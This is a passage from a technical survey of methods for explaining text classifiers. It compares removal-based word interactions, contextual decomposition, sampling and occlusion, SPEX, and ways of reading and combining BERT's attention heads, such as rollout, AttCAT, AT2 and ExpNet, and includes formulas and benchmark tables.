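The interaction also measures how much "not" changes the effect of "good". Adding "good" raises the score by 1.5 without "not" and lowers it by 1.7 with it. So a method that rates "favorite" as negative in "used to be my favorite" may be correctly describing its effect in that sentence. Shapley values average each word's effect with and without the other, which gives −0.1 for "good" and −1.9 for "not". These add up to the correct total, but they don't show that the classifier treats "good" as praise when it stands alone.

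The formula should use scores, not probabilities. Suppose two unrelated words of praise each raise the score by 3, starting from 0. Their interaction in scores is zero. The corresponding probabilities are 0.5 with neither word, 0.953 with one and 0.998 with both, which would give an interaction of −0.41 only because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Redundancy can also produce a large interaction. If a review contains "dreadful" twice, the score for the negative class might be 3.0 with both occurrences, 2.8 with only one and 0 with neither. The interaction is −2.6, although neither word changes the meaning of the other. Reporting all four scores is therefore better than reporting the interaction alone.

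The result also depends on which of the other words in the text are kept. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) describes two general versions of the formula. The Möbius transform hides all the other words, and for two parts it is the same as the formula above. The Shapley–Taylor index averages the formula over all selections of the other words, with more weight on selections that keep few of them. The most natural choice for explaining one prediction is to leave the rest of the text in place.

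### Testing a phrase extracted from attention

The test works for any classifier that outputs scores, whatever rule selected the phrase:

1. Split the phrase into two parts, such as "not at all" and "convincing".
2. Run the classifier on the full text, on the text without each part, and on the text without either.
3. Combine the four scores with the formula.
4. Do the same for other pairs of neighbouring parts in the text, as a baseline.

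Comprehensiveness uses only two of these four texts, the full one and the one without the whole phrase. If it isn't obvious where to split a phrase of $L$ words, a program can try all $L-1$ places in $2L$ runs of the classifier, because every split shares those two texts. The program can also measure the interaction between the phrase and the words just outside it. A large interaction suggests that the threshold has cut the phrase too short, for example by keeping "convincing" and dropping "not".

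Three of the four texts are missing words, so how the words are removed matters. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, found that deleting irrelevant words sometimes changed a prediction a lot because it broke the grammar. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces each removed word with a mask token and describes this as a clean baseline. That seems optimistic, given Hase and colleagues' finding that a classifier's output on an unfamiliar placeholder depends on chance factors in training.

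### Rules extracted from an LSTM

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, used word scores to find the phrases that an LSTM relies on across a whole dataset. An LSTM updates its memory $c_j$ after each word $j$, and they converted each update into a factor for each class $i$:

$$\beta_{i,j} = \exp\!\big(W_i\,(o_T \odot (\tanh c_j - \tanh c_{j-1}))\big).$$

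$W_i$ holds the output weights for the class, and $o_T$ controls how much of the memory reaches the output after the last word. The product of all the words' factors is the exponential of the class's score, so a factor above 1 raises the score and a factor below 1 lowers it. A second version also accounts for how much of each update the LSTM later forgets.

Their program collected runs of consecutive words with factors above 1.1 for either class. To score a phrase, it multiplied the factors of its words, averaged the product over every occurrence of the phrase, and divided the average for one class by the average for the other. High-scoring phrases for negative Yelp reviews included "never go back there" and "not worth the money".

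Murdoch and Szlam checked the phrases by building a classifier that goes down the ranked list and returns the class of the first phrase it finds in the text. The table shows accuracy in per cent on Yelp reviews, film-review sentences (SST) and questions about films.

| Classifier | Yelp | SST | Film questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LSTM | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |
| Rules, allowing for forgetting | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
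| Rules, ignoring forgetting | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Rules from gradient scores | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |

The rules did well for such a simple classifier, and much better than rules based on gradients. They were not compared with attention. Like the naive Bayes test of pooled attention words, this test shows that the phrases predict the label, but not that the LSTM used them.

The rules fail when words outside the phrase change its meaning. One reviewer called the story "a great subject for a movie" and then complained that Hollywood had squandered it. The LSTM correctly labelled the review negative, but the rule for "is a great" labelled it positive.

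These scores indicate which class a phrase supports, but they can't separate an interaction between words from the effects of single words. A phrase's score is a product of one factor per word, so within any one text its logarithm is a sum over the words. "Not worth the money" can score as negative because the LSTM has already processed "not" when it reaches "worth", so the factor for "worth" includes the effect of the negation.

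Du and colleagues' method, REAT, has the same limitation. They introduce it with the sentence "I do not dislike cabin cruisers", where "not" reverses the effect of "dislike". To score a phrase, REAT subtracts the part of the hidden state that came before it, then allows for later forgetting. Expanding the formula shows that the phrase score is exactly the sum of the word scores, so subtracting the word scores from the phrase score always leaves zero.

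REAT can still find a phrase's direction with little compute, since a single run of the network provides the scores for every phrase. Du and colleagues tested it on 142 film reviews with two parts joined by "but", deleting the part with the higher score. With an LSTM, this lowered the predicted probability by 0.318 on average, compared with 0.253 for the best of the other methods. The comparison did not include attention.

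### Splitting the network's output

Contextual decomposition, the method in *Beyond Word Importance*, can separate a phrase from its surroundings. It splits every hidden state of an LSTM into two parts,

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t,$$

where $\beta_t$ comes from the phrase alone and $\gamma_t$ from everything that involves other words. At the end of the text, the output weights turn $\beta_T$ into a score for the phrase.

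An LSTM multiplies some of its internal values together. If one value is $a_p + a_r$ and another is $b_p + b_r$, where $p$ marks the part from the phrase and $r$ marks the rest, their product has four terms. The method assigns $a_p b_p$ to the phrase and the other three terms to the rest.

The network also passes sums through curved functions such as tanh, where the effect of one input depends on the other. The method averages the effect of adding the phrase first and adding it second:

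$$L(y_p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_p) + \tanh(y_p + y_r) - \tanh(y_r)\big].$$

For $y_p = 1$ and $y_r = -2$, the phrase gets 0.48 and the rest gets −1.24. These add up to −0.76, which is tanh(−1), the full value being split.

On the Yelp example, the method rated "used to be" as strongly negative and "my favorite" as strongly positive. Murdoch and colleagues then looked for SST reviews in which a phrase covering between a third and two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole review. They measured how well each method separated the positive phrases from the negative ones, on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation).

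| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.74 |
| Gradient | 0.61 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 |
| Murdoch and Szlam's method | 0 |

Integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank text to the real one, rated 87% of the positive phrases as negative. Murdoch and colleagues did not test attention here either, although they say nobody had evaluated it as an explanation.

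People labelled the sentiment of the phrases, so the test measures plausibility. It is evidence of faithfulness only if the LSTM has learned roughly the same sentiments as those labels. That is a reasonable assumption for a classifier with 87% accuracy, but it could fail for the phrases that the classifier misinterprets.

To measure negation, Murdoch and colleagues took the score of a whole phrase, such as "isn't a bad film", and subtracted the scores of "isn't" and "a bad film". This matches the removal formula, whose fourth term, the score of an empty phrase, is zero here. The interactions clearly separated positive negations from negative ones such as "isn't very interesting". With leave-one-out, the two groups overlapped around zero.

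### Sampling the words around a phrase

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, found a flaw in contextual decomposition. The formula for tanh includes $y_r$, which comes from the rest of the sentence, so the score of "my favorite" can change when the words before it change. When measuring the interaction in "not interesting", if the score for "interesting" already includes some of the negation, subtracting that score from the phrase's score removes part of the interaction.

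Their solution, sampling and occlusion (SOC), replaces the words around the phrase with alternatives suggested by a language model. For each alternative context, the program compares the classifier's score with the phrase present and with the phrase replaced by padding. The phrase's score is the average difference:

$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[f(p,\, c_k) - f(\text{padding},\, c_k)\big],$$

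where $c_k$ is the text with its $k$-th set of sampled neighbours. They used 20 samples and replaced ten words near the phrase. Because the method needs only the classifier's output, it works for BERT as well as for an LSTM. They also added the same kind of sampling to contextual decomposition.

The table shows the correlation between each method's phrase scores and people's sentiment ratings of phrases in film reviews.

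| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Contextual decomposition with sampling | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| GradSHAP, an additive method | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Feeding in the phrase alone | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Removing the phrase from its own sentence | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.31 | 0.47 |

Sampling doubled the correlation with human ratings for contextual decomposition on BERT. But GradSHAP, which treats importance as a sum over words, came close to the best scores. Most of the rated phrases probably contain no negation or reversal, so a method could have a high average correlation and still score phrases such as "used to be my favorite" badly. Like Murdoch and colleagues' test, this one used human ratings and did not include attention.

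Feeding the phrase to the classifier by itself is much simpler and did almost as well on the LSTM. Jin and colleagues showed that this method can fail by training another LSTM on the usual reviews plus single words with reversed labels. The new LSTM classified reviews as accurately as before, but the correlation for phrases fed in alone fell to 0.09, while the correlation with sampling stayed above 0.55. Sufficiency has the same weakness because it also tests the phrase alone.

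*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition (2024)* adapts contextual decomposition to transformers, but uses it to identify which internal components matter, not to score phrases.

### What direct scoring costs

Unlike cumulative attention, the methods that can show an interaction need extra computation for every phrase.

| Method | Direction | Interaction | Extra computation |
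|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative attention | no | no | almost none |
| REAT | yes | no | almost none |
| Removal test | yes | yes | three more runs |
| Contextual decomposition | yes | yes | one split pass per phrase or part |
| Sampling and occlusion | yes | yes | 40 runs per phrase or part |

Measuring one interaction with sampling and occlusion takes 120 runs, 40 for the phrase and 40 for each of its two parts. This is practical for checking a phrase that attention has already selected, but not for searching a long text. To cover every pair of words, the removal test needs 46 runs for a nine-word sentence and 125,251 for a 500-word text, even without testing groups of three or more.

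### Interactions in current language models

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) greatly reduces the computation these searches need. In its example sentence, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words rate both "never" and "fails" as positive, while SPEX finds that the two words work as a pair. It assumes that only a few of the possible interactions matter, and uses techniques from error-correcting codes to choose which words to hide in each run. This lets it handle about 1,000 words or sentences, compared with about 20 for methods that try every combination.

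SPEX measures interactions with a Fourier transform. For a text with two parts, the pair's coefficient is the removal interaction divided by four, so "not good" would score −0.8. For longer texts, the coefficient averages this quantity over all the ways of hiding the other words.

SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for a text of 100 words. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this roughly tenfold by using another regularity, that when a group of words has a strong interaction, smaller groups within it usually do too. It runs the model on randomly masked texts, trains decision trees to predict the model's outputs, and reads the interactions from the trees. It predicted the model's outputs on new masked texts about 15 to 25% better than a method that scores words separately.

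A random mask hides about half the words on average, so this accuracy mostly describes how the model treats text with many words missing. A phrase that matters in such text may matter less in the full review. Once the search has found a candidate phrase, the removal test can check this in only a few runs.

SPEX can also find interactions between words that are too far apart to fit in a short unbroken phrase. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a language model from 2024, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. Single-word scores attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", whereas SPEX found that both occurrences had a joint effect with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was following the familiar version of the puzzle.

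Baniecki and colleagues instead measure how much the presence of one word changes the importance score of another. This works with any scoring method that can process masked texts, including those based on attention. In an example with Google's Gemma 3, "embolism" raised the score of "pulmonary", but "pulmonary" lowered the score of "embolism". The removal formula gives one number for the pair, so it would not show this difference. The researchers present their language-model results as a qualitative demonstration and say that a proper comparison would need tests of faithfulness.

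Applying this idea directly to attention weights requires care because they must sum to 1. If "not" has a weight of 0.22 and "convincing" has 0.40, deleting "not" raises "convincing" to 0.51 even if its raw score stays the same. Comparing the raw scores before the softmax would avoid this effect.

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, included attention when they compared explanations made of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. They tested BERT and BART on tasks with two texts, such as a claim and the evidence for it, and gave each type of explanation the same number of tokens. Single words did better on comprehensiveness, and pairs of phrases did better on sufficiency. But the score for a pair of phrases was the average of the scores for the word pairs inside it, so the comparison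 did not test whether the words in a phrase act together.

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, studied models that take a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option. They computed exact removal scores for single decisions and found that scores for words and pairs of words were enough for short texts. Forcing a model to add up separate word contributions made its explanations exact but lowered its accuracy by about 30 points.

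They also found that interaction scores could detect redundant evidence when a commercial model rounded its probabilities to two decimals. Rounding can change each of the four terms in the removal formula by up to 0.005, so it can change the interaction by up to 0.02. An effect as large as a negation's would still be detectable, but a small interaction might just be rounding error.

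## Which attention to read in a transformer

Every extraction rule starts from a single row of weights, but BERT produces 144 tables of weights for each text, which must first be turned into one row. For a text of 512 tokens, the longest BERT accepts, this means reducing 37.7 million weights to 512.

Researchers read attention from different layers and heads, and rarely explain their choice. FRESH averages the heads of the second-to-last layer. Pavlopoulos and colleagues average the heads of the last layer, as the anaesthesia study does with Llama 3. Eilertsen and colleagues read one head in the eighth layer.

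### Heads, layers and directions

Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, break the choice into three steps:

1. Average the heads in each layer, multiply them, or keep a single head.
2. Average the resulting layers, multiply them, or keep a single layer.
3. From the one remaining table, take the weights that the classification token gives to each token (its row) or the weights that each token gives to it (its column). Alternatively, take the mean or the maximum of every token's column.

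In a model with 12 heads and 12 layers, the first two steps have 14 options each and the third has four, so a single text has 784 possible rows.

Even the direction in which attention is read can change which word ranks first. Suppose the input to a two-layer transformer with one head per layer is "not good", which makes three tokens with the classification token. Each row of the table below lists the attention weights from one position to all three tokens.

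| Position | Layer 1: class. token | Layer 1: "not" | Layer 1: "good" | Layer 2: class. token | Layer 2: "not" | Layer 2: "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class. token | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "not" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "good" | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the second layer, the classification token attends to "good" with weight 0.6 and to "not" with weight 0.2, so its row ranks "good" first. Its column ranks "not" first, because "not" attends to the classification token with weight 0.6 and "good" does so with a weight of only 0.1. The row and column still disagree in the same way when the two layers are averaged.

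In the last layer, the classification token's row is the better choice because BERT's output layer reads only that token's final vector. The weights in the column affect only the final vectors of the other tokens, so changing them would not change any prediction. In earlier layers, both the row and the column can affect the prediction.

### Attention rollout

The row has a problem too, because its weights apply to hidden states that already mix several words. In the example, 0.9 of the first-layer attention at the position of "good" went to "not". Attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020), is meant to trace the weights back to the original words.

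Each transformer layer adds the output of its attention to the vector that was already there, through what is called a skip connection. Rollout therefore averages each layer's table $W_l$ with the identity matrix $I$, in which every position gives all its weight to itself, and multiplies the results from the last layer down to the first:

$$A_l = \tfrac12 W_l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1 .$$

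If a layer has several heads, $W_l$ is the average of their attention weights. The row of $R$ for the classification token still sums to 1, so all the extraction rules work on it.

In the example, the classification token's row in $A_2$ is 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The word "not" can reach the classification token by three routes: through that token itself (0.6 × 0.05), through the position of "not" (0.1 × 0.9) and through the position of "good" (0.3 × 0.45). These add up to 0.255. "Good" gets 0.20, so rollout ranks "not" above "good", although the last layer gave "good" three times as much attention as "not".

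This result depends on the equal split between attention and the skip connection. In *AttCAT*, Qiang, Pan and colleagues cite research on BERT in which about three times as much information went through the skip connection as through attention. With one quarter for attention and three quarters for the skip connection, "good" gets 0.14 and "not" gets 0.10, which reverses the order again. Rollout also ignores the size of the vectors that attention adds up.

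Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and compared the effects with how each method ranked the words. The correlation was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the last layer's attention, but the first layer's attention alone reached 0.69. Both rollout and the last layer's attention did poorly on a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Across 100 sentences, their rankings had correlations with gradients of 0.13 and 0.09, respectively.

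*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticizes the evaluation of rollout for using only measures taken from the network itself, but those are the right measures for faithfulness. The paper also offers an alternative that explains each class separately, which rollout can't do.

Rollout has done poorly in later tests on classifiers. Qiang and colleagues deleted the top-ranked words from texts in six datasets. On four of them, deleting the words rollout ranked highest lowered the predicted probability less than deleting those ranked highest by ordinary attention. On film-review sentences, Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, compared rollout's words with those marked by people and measured an F1 of 0.133, against 0.327 for last-layer attention and 0.258 for random words. Qiang and colleagues attribute rollout's poor results to the deeper layers, where attention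 is almost uniform. Multiplying by a nearly uniform table averages away the differences from earlier layers.

In classifiers built from models such as Llama, tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the first words of a text collect extra weight at every layer. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for this before applying rollout.

### Separators and full stops

BERT puts a separator token at the end of each text, and often attends to it more than to any word. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, each containing two separators. More than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separators, compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. Heads in the deepest layers attended heavily to full stops and commas.

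Clark and colleagues think a head attends to the separator when its usual function doesn't apply. For example, one head links direct objects to their verbs, and for words that aren't nouns it attends mostly to the separator. Gradients support this explanation. From the fifth layer on, small changes in the attention on separators barely affected BERT's output.

They studied BERT before it was trained for any particular task. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) found much the same after training it on seven tasks. In the last layer, the classification token attended most to the separator in four tasks, including film-review sentiment, and to punctuation in the other three.

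This can ruin a cumulative threshold. Suppose a row for "The plot was not at all convincing to me." gives 0.55 to the separator, 0.10 to the full stop and 0.05 to the classification token. The nine words share the other 0.30 in the same proportions as in the earlier example. With a threshold of 0.6, the phrase depends on which tokens the program drops before applying the threshold.

| Dropped | Rescaled to sum to 1 | Extracted phrase |
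|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | the full stop and the separator (0.65) |
| Both special tokens | no | none, because only 0.40 is left |
| Both special tokens | yes | "convincing to me." (0.65) |
| Special tokens and full stop | yes | "not at all convincing" (0.72) |

The full stop alone determines whether the extracted phrase reads as praise or as a complaint. The last phrase is the most sensible, but it has 0.72 of the attention on words and only 0.22 of the attention in the original row. A program should print the dropped share next to the phrase, since a reader will otherwise assume the classifier gave most of its attention to those four words.

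The result also depends on whether the program rescales before or after averaging the heads. Suppose one head gives 0.90 to the separator, 0.09 to "to" and 0.01 to "not", and another gives them 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. Averaging first and then dropping the separator gives "not" 0.57 and "to" 0.43. Dropping the separator and rescaling each head first gives "not" 0.36 and "to" 0.64, because the 0.10 left in the first head now counts as much as the 0.80 left in the second. If Clark and colleagues are right about separators, averaging first is safer.

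Some heads may not be worth reading. Kovaleva and colleagues replaced the attention weights of one head at a time with equal weights, without retraining, and in every task some of these replacements improved the results, by up to 1.2 points. Doing this to the entire first layer improved the results on one task by 3.2 points. The researchers measured overall performance, so a head that seems useless on average could still be important for a few texts.

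### Picking the best row for each text

Mylonas and colleagues let a program choose among the 784 rows separately for each text. The program replaces one token at a time with the token that BERT uses for unknown words, and records how far the predicted probability $p$ falls. It then scores each row by

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} \frac{p(x) - p(x^{(-i)})}{r_i},$$

where $S$ is the number of tokens, $x^{(-i)}$ is the text with token $i$ replaced, and $r_i$ is the token's rank in that row. The score is high when the tokens with the most attention are the ones whose replacement lowers the probability most. (A longer version of the formula handles negative weights.)

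The table compares this with the usual rule, which averages all heads and layers and takes the classification token's row. "One fixed choice" means the program picked one combination using a set of texts and used it for the rest. The human-match figure is the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| BERT classifier and measure | Usual rule | One fixed choice | Best for each text | LIME | Integrated gradients |
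|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, removal score | 0.132 | 0.137 | 0.242 | 0.011 | 0.062 |
| Film reviews, human match | 0.176 | 0.183 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.169 |
| HateXplain, removal score | 0.455 | 0.465 | 0.528 | 0.180 | 0.487 |
| HateXplain, human match | 0.366 | 0.374 | 0.369 | 0.296 | 0.391 |
| Sentence pairs, removal score | 0.246 | 0.453 | 0.636 | 0.292 | 0.277 |
| Sentence pairs, human match | 0.411 | 0.510 | 0.500 | 0.477 | 0.446 |

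As with Chrysostomou and Aletras's search, the higher removal scores in the "best for each text" column result from how the program chooses. LIME and integrated gradients had only one attempt each. The fixed choice is a fairer test, and helped a lot on sentence pairs but hardly at all on the other two datasets.

A more basic objection is that the program has to measure the effect of replacing every token before it can score anything. Ranking the tokens directly by those effects would give the highest possible score without attention. The method essentially finds the attention row that most resembles a leave-one-out ranking. It also takes 132 seconds for an average film review, compared with about 0.01 seconds for a fixed rule.

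Mylonas and colleagues also counted how often each option best matched the human marks on individual texts. Averaging the layers was best for 36% of texts, and averaging the heads for 27%. The classification token's row was best for 43%, and its column for 24%. The usual choices were therefore best more often than the alternatives, but none was best for most texts.

### Attention with gradients across all layers

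AttCAT, the method that Qiang and colleagues propose, avoids choosing a layer by adding up all of them. For token $i$ and class $c$, the score is

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} \bar\alpha_i^{\,l} \left( \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_i^{\,l}} \cdot h_i^{\,l} \right).$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the token's vector after layer $l$, $y_c$ is the classifier's score for the class, and $\bar\alpha_i^l$ is the token's attention weight averaged over heads. The part in brackets estimates how much the vector contributes to the class score, and can be negative. The attention times gradient method used with recurrent classifiers instead takes the gradient with respect to the attention weight.

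The table shows the average fall in BERT's predicted probability after deleting the words that each method ranked highest, for several amounts of deletion.

| Method | SST-2 | Yelp | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 0.331 | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Rollout | 0.286 | 0.277 | 0.331 |
| The class-specific method from 2020 | 0.354 | 0.434 | 0.421 |
| AttCAT without attention | 0.352 | 0.421 | 0.406 |
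| AttCAT | 0.371 | 0.473 | 0.528 |

AttCAT also did best on two of the other three datasets, but tied for sixth out of eight methods on pairs of questions from Quora. Multiplying by attention helped considerably on long reviews, so the weights add useful information to the gradients. However, the comparison doesn't include random deletion.

In the example "i do not like this movie", which BERT classified as negative, AttCAT gave the separator a score of zero, so we don't have to decide whether to drop it. It gave 0.08 to "do", 0.72 to "not" and −0.37 to "like". These signs make sense for single words but work less well for choosing phrases. The run of words with the highest total is "do not", at 0.80, which leaves out the word being negated because adding "like" lowers the total to 0.43.

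### Long documents

Another option is to ignore the 144 tables and train one new attention layer on top of the transformer. Kamil Bujel tried this in a 2022 thesis, *Finding the Needle in a Haystack*, using a design that had worked well on single sentences. The new layer gives each token a score between 0 and 1, and a token counts as evidence if its score is at least 0.5. Training uses only the label of the whole text. It rewards correct predictions of that label, and also pushes the lowest token score towards 0 and the highest towards the label (1 for a positive text, 0 for a negative one).

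With long texts, most scores stayed close to 1, even when the text was negative. Bujel suspects this is because the two extra rules adjust only the highest and lowest scores at each step. That may be enough for a sentence of 20 tokens but not for a review of several hundred.

He added a rule that pulls the average score towards the label, so that every token gets some signal. These F1 scores are percentages from single development runs with RoBERTa, which is closely related to BERT. The essays are by learners of English, and their grammatical errors are the evidence to find.

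| Texts | Original: label | Original: tokens | With the new rule: label | With the new rule: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam essays | 86.4 | 22.1 | 83.7 | 25.1 |
| Practice essays | 96.6 | 17.3 | 80.4 | 27.0 |
| Film reviews, positive evidence | 91.6 | 6.4 | 90.8 | 13.2 |
| Film reviews, negative evidence | 91.0 | 7.1 | 90.6 | 16.3 |

The original design classified the texts well, but its token scores were nearly worthless. Marking every word in the essays as an error would score about 23% and 17%. The new rule helped, but the scores for film reviews remained low, and the classifier became much worse at classifying the practice essays.

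Bujel also ran the transformer on each sentence separately and applied the new attention layer to all the document's tokens together. This was 30 to 65% faster than a transformer designed for long texts and ranked the tokens substantially better, though it classified documents less well. Running the transformer on separate sentences also keeps information from other sentences out of each token's vector, which makes a high score easier to interpret.

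### Learning which heads to trust

Instead of choosing a rule by hand, one can learn how much each head should count, and the result depends on what the training tries to predict. Cohen-Wang and colleagues train their method, AT2, to predict the effects of removal. The score of a token, phrase or sentence $s$ is

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{l,h} \sum_{i \in s} a_i^{(l,h)},$$

where $a_i^{(l,h)}$ is the attention that token $i$ gets from head $h$ of layer $l$ while the model writes its answer, and $\theta_{l,h}$ is a learned number for that head. To learn these numbers, they took 2,000 examples and hid a random half of the tokens 32 times in each. They then adjusted the numbers until the total score of the visible tokens tracked the probability of the model's original answer.

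AT2 has to be trained once, which takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Explaining a new answer then needs no further runs. In tests on three language models with at most 8 billion parameters, AT2 matched methods that need at least 32 runs for every answer, and it did better than gradients. Training on general instructions worked about as well as training on the task itself. The numbers learned from single tokens also worked for sentences.

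AT2 suits phrase extraction because a phrase's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. For the same reason, it can't show interactions between tokens, such as the one in "not good", as Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that a model choosing between "cat" and "dog" attends to evidence for both. A classifier might likewise attend to praise in a review that it labels negative.

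They tested models that write answers, not classifiers. A BERT classifier would need only 144 such numbers, and one could fit them to the change in the predicted class's score. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to images, using the attention of 1,152 heads to predict the effect of blocking each region. It averages the attention within a region instead of adding it up, so large regions have no automatic advantage.

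Mihaila's method, ExpNet, learns from human judgement instead. For each token, this small network takes 24 attention weights, those to and from the classification token in each of the 12 heads of BERT's last layer. It predicts whether a person would mark the token as a reason for the label. Mihaila trained it on two tasks and tested it on a third. People marked all the test texts and the training texts for hate speech, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the training texts for the other two tasks.

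| Method (F1 with human marks) | Film-review sentences | Grammatical errors | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Best other method | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| AttCAT | 0.280 | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| Random words | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

ExpNet's lead is partly due to the cut-offs. For grammatical errors, the other methods had to select 15 words, nearly the entire sentence, so they found almost every marked word, but only about 21% of the words they selected were marked. Random selection beat all of these methods, though its score of 0.387 is suspicious because marking every word should give only about 0.36. On film reviews, ExpNet found twice as many marked words as the best other method but was less precise. When Mihaila compared rankings without a cut-off, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than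 ExpNet on grammar and hate speech.

Mihaila did not test whether removing the words ExpNet selects changes BERT's predictions, and argues that agreement with people is the sounder standard. However, on hate speech, ExpNet did best (0.503) when it used only attention from the words to the classification token. In the last layer, those weights cannot affect BERT's prediction. They can still help find the words that people would mark, but a good match based on them is not evidence that BERT used those words.

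### Access to the weights

All these methods need access to the inside of the model, and some need more than attention.

| Method | Fitted beforehand to | Scores | Needed for each new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | nothing | tokens | complete attention tables |
| Best row for each text | nothing | tokens or sentences | attention and one run per token or sentence |
| AttCAT | nothing | tokens, for a chosen class | attention, hidden states and gradients |
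| AT2 | removal effects | tokens or sentences | attention from every head |
| ExpNet | human marks | tokens | last-layer attention |

Fast implementations of attention, such as FlashAttention, do not store the tables of attention weights, but a program can recompute the weights it needs from saved hidden states. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that AT2, including this step, took less than half the time of one ordinary run of the model.

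A hospital that runs its own classifier can therefore use any of these methods, as can anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Someone who uses a commercial model through an online service normally gets text, sometimes with probabilities, but no attention weights. The provider could extract phrases and send them with the prediction. The customer couldn't check how the provider had combined the heads, but could delete a phrase, send the text again and see whether the label changes.
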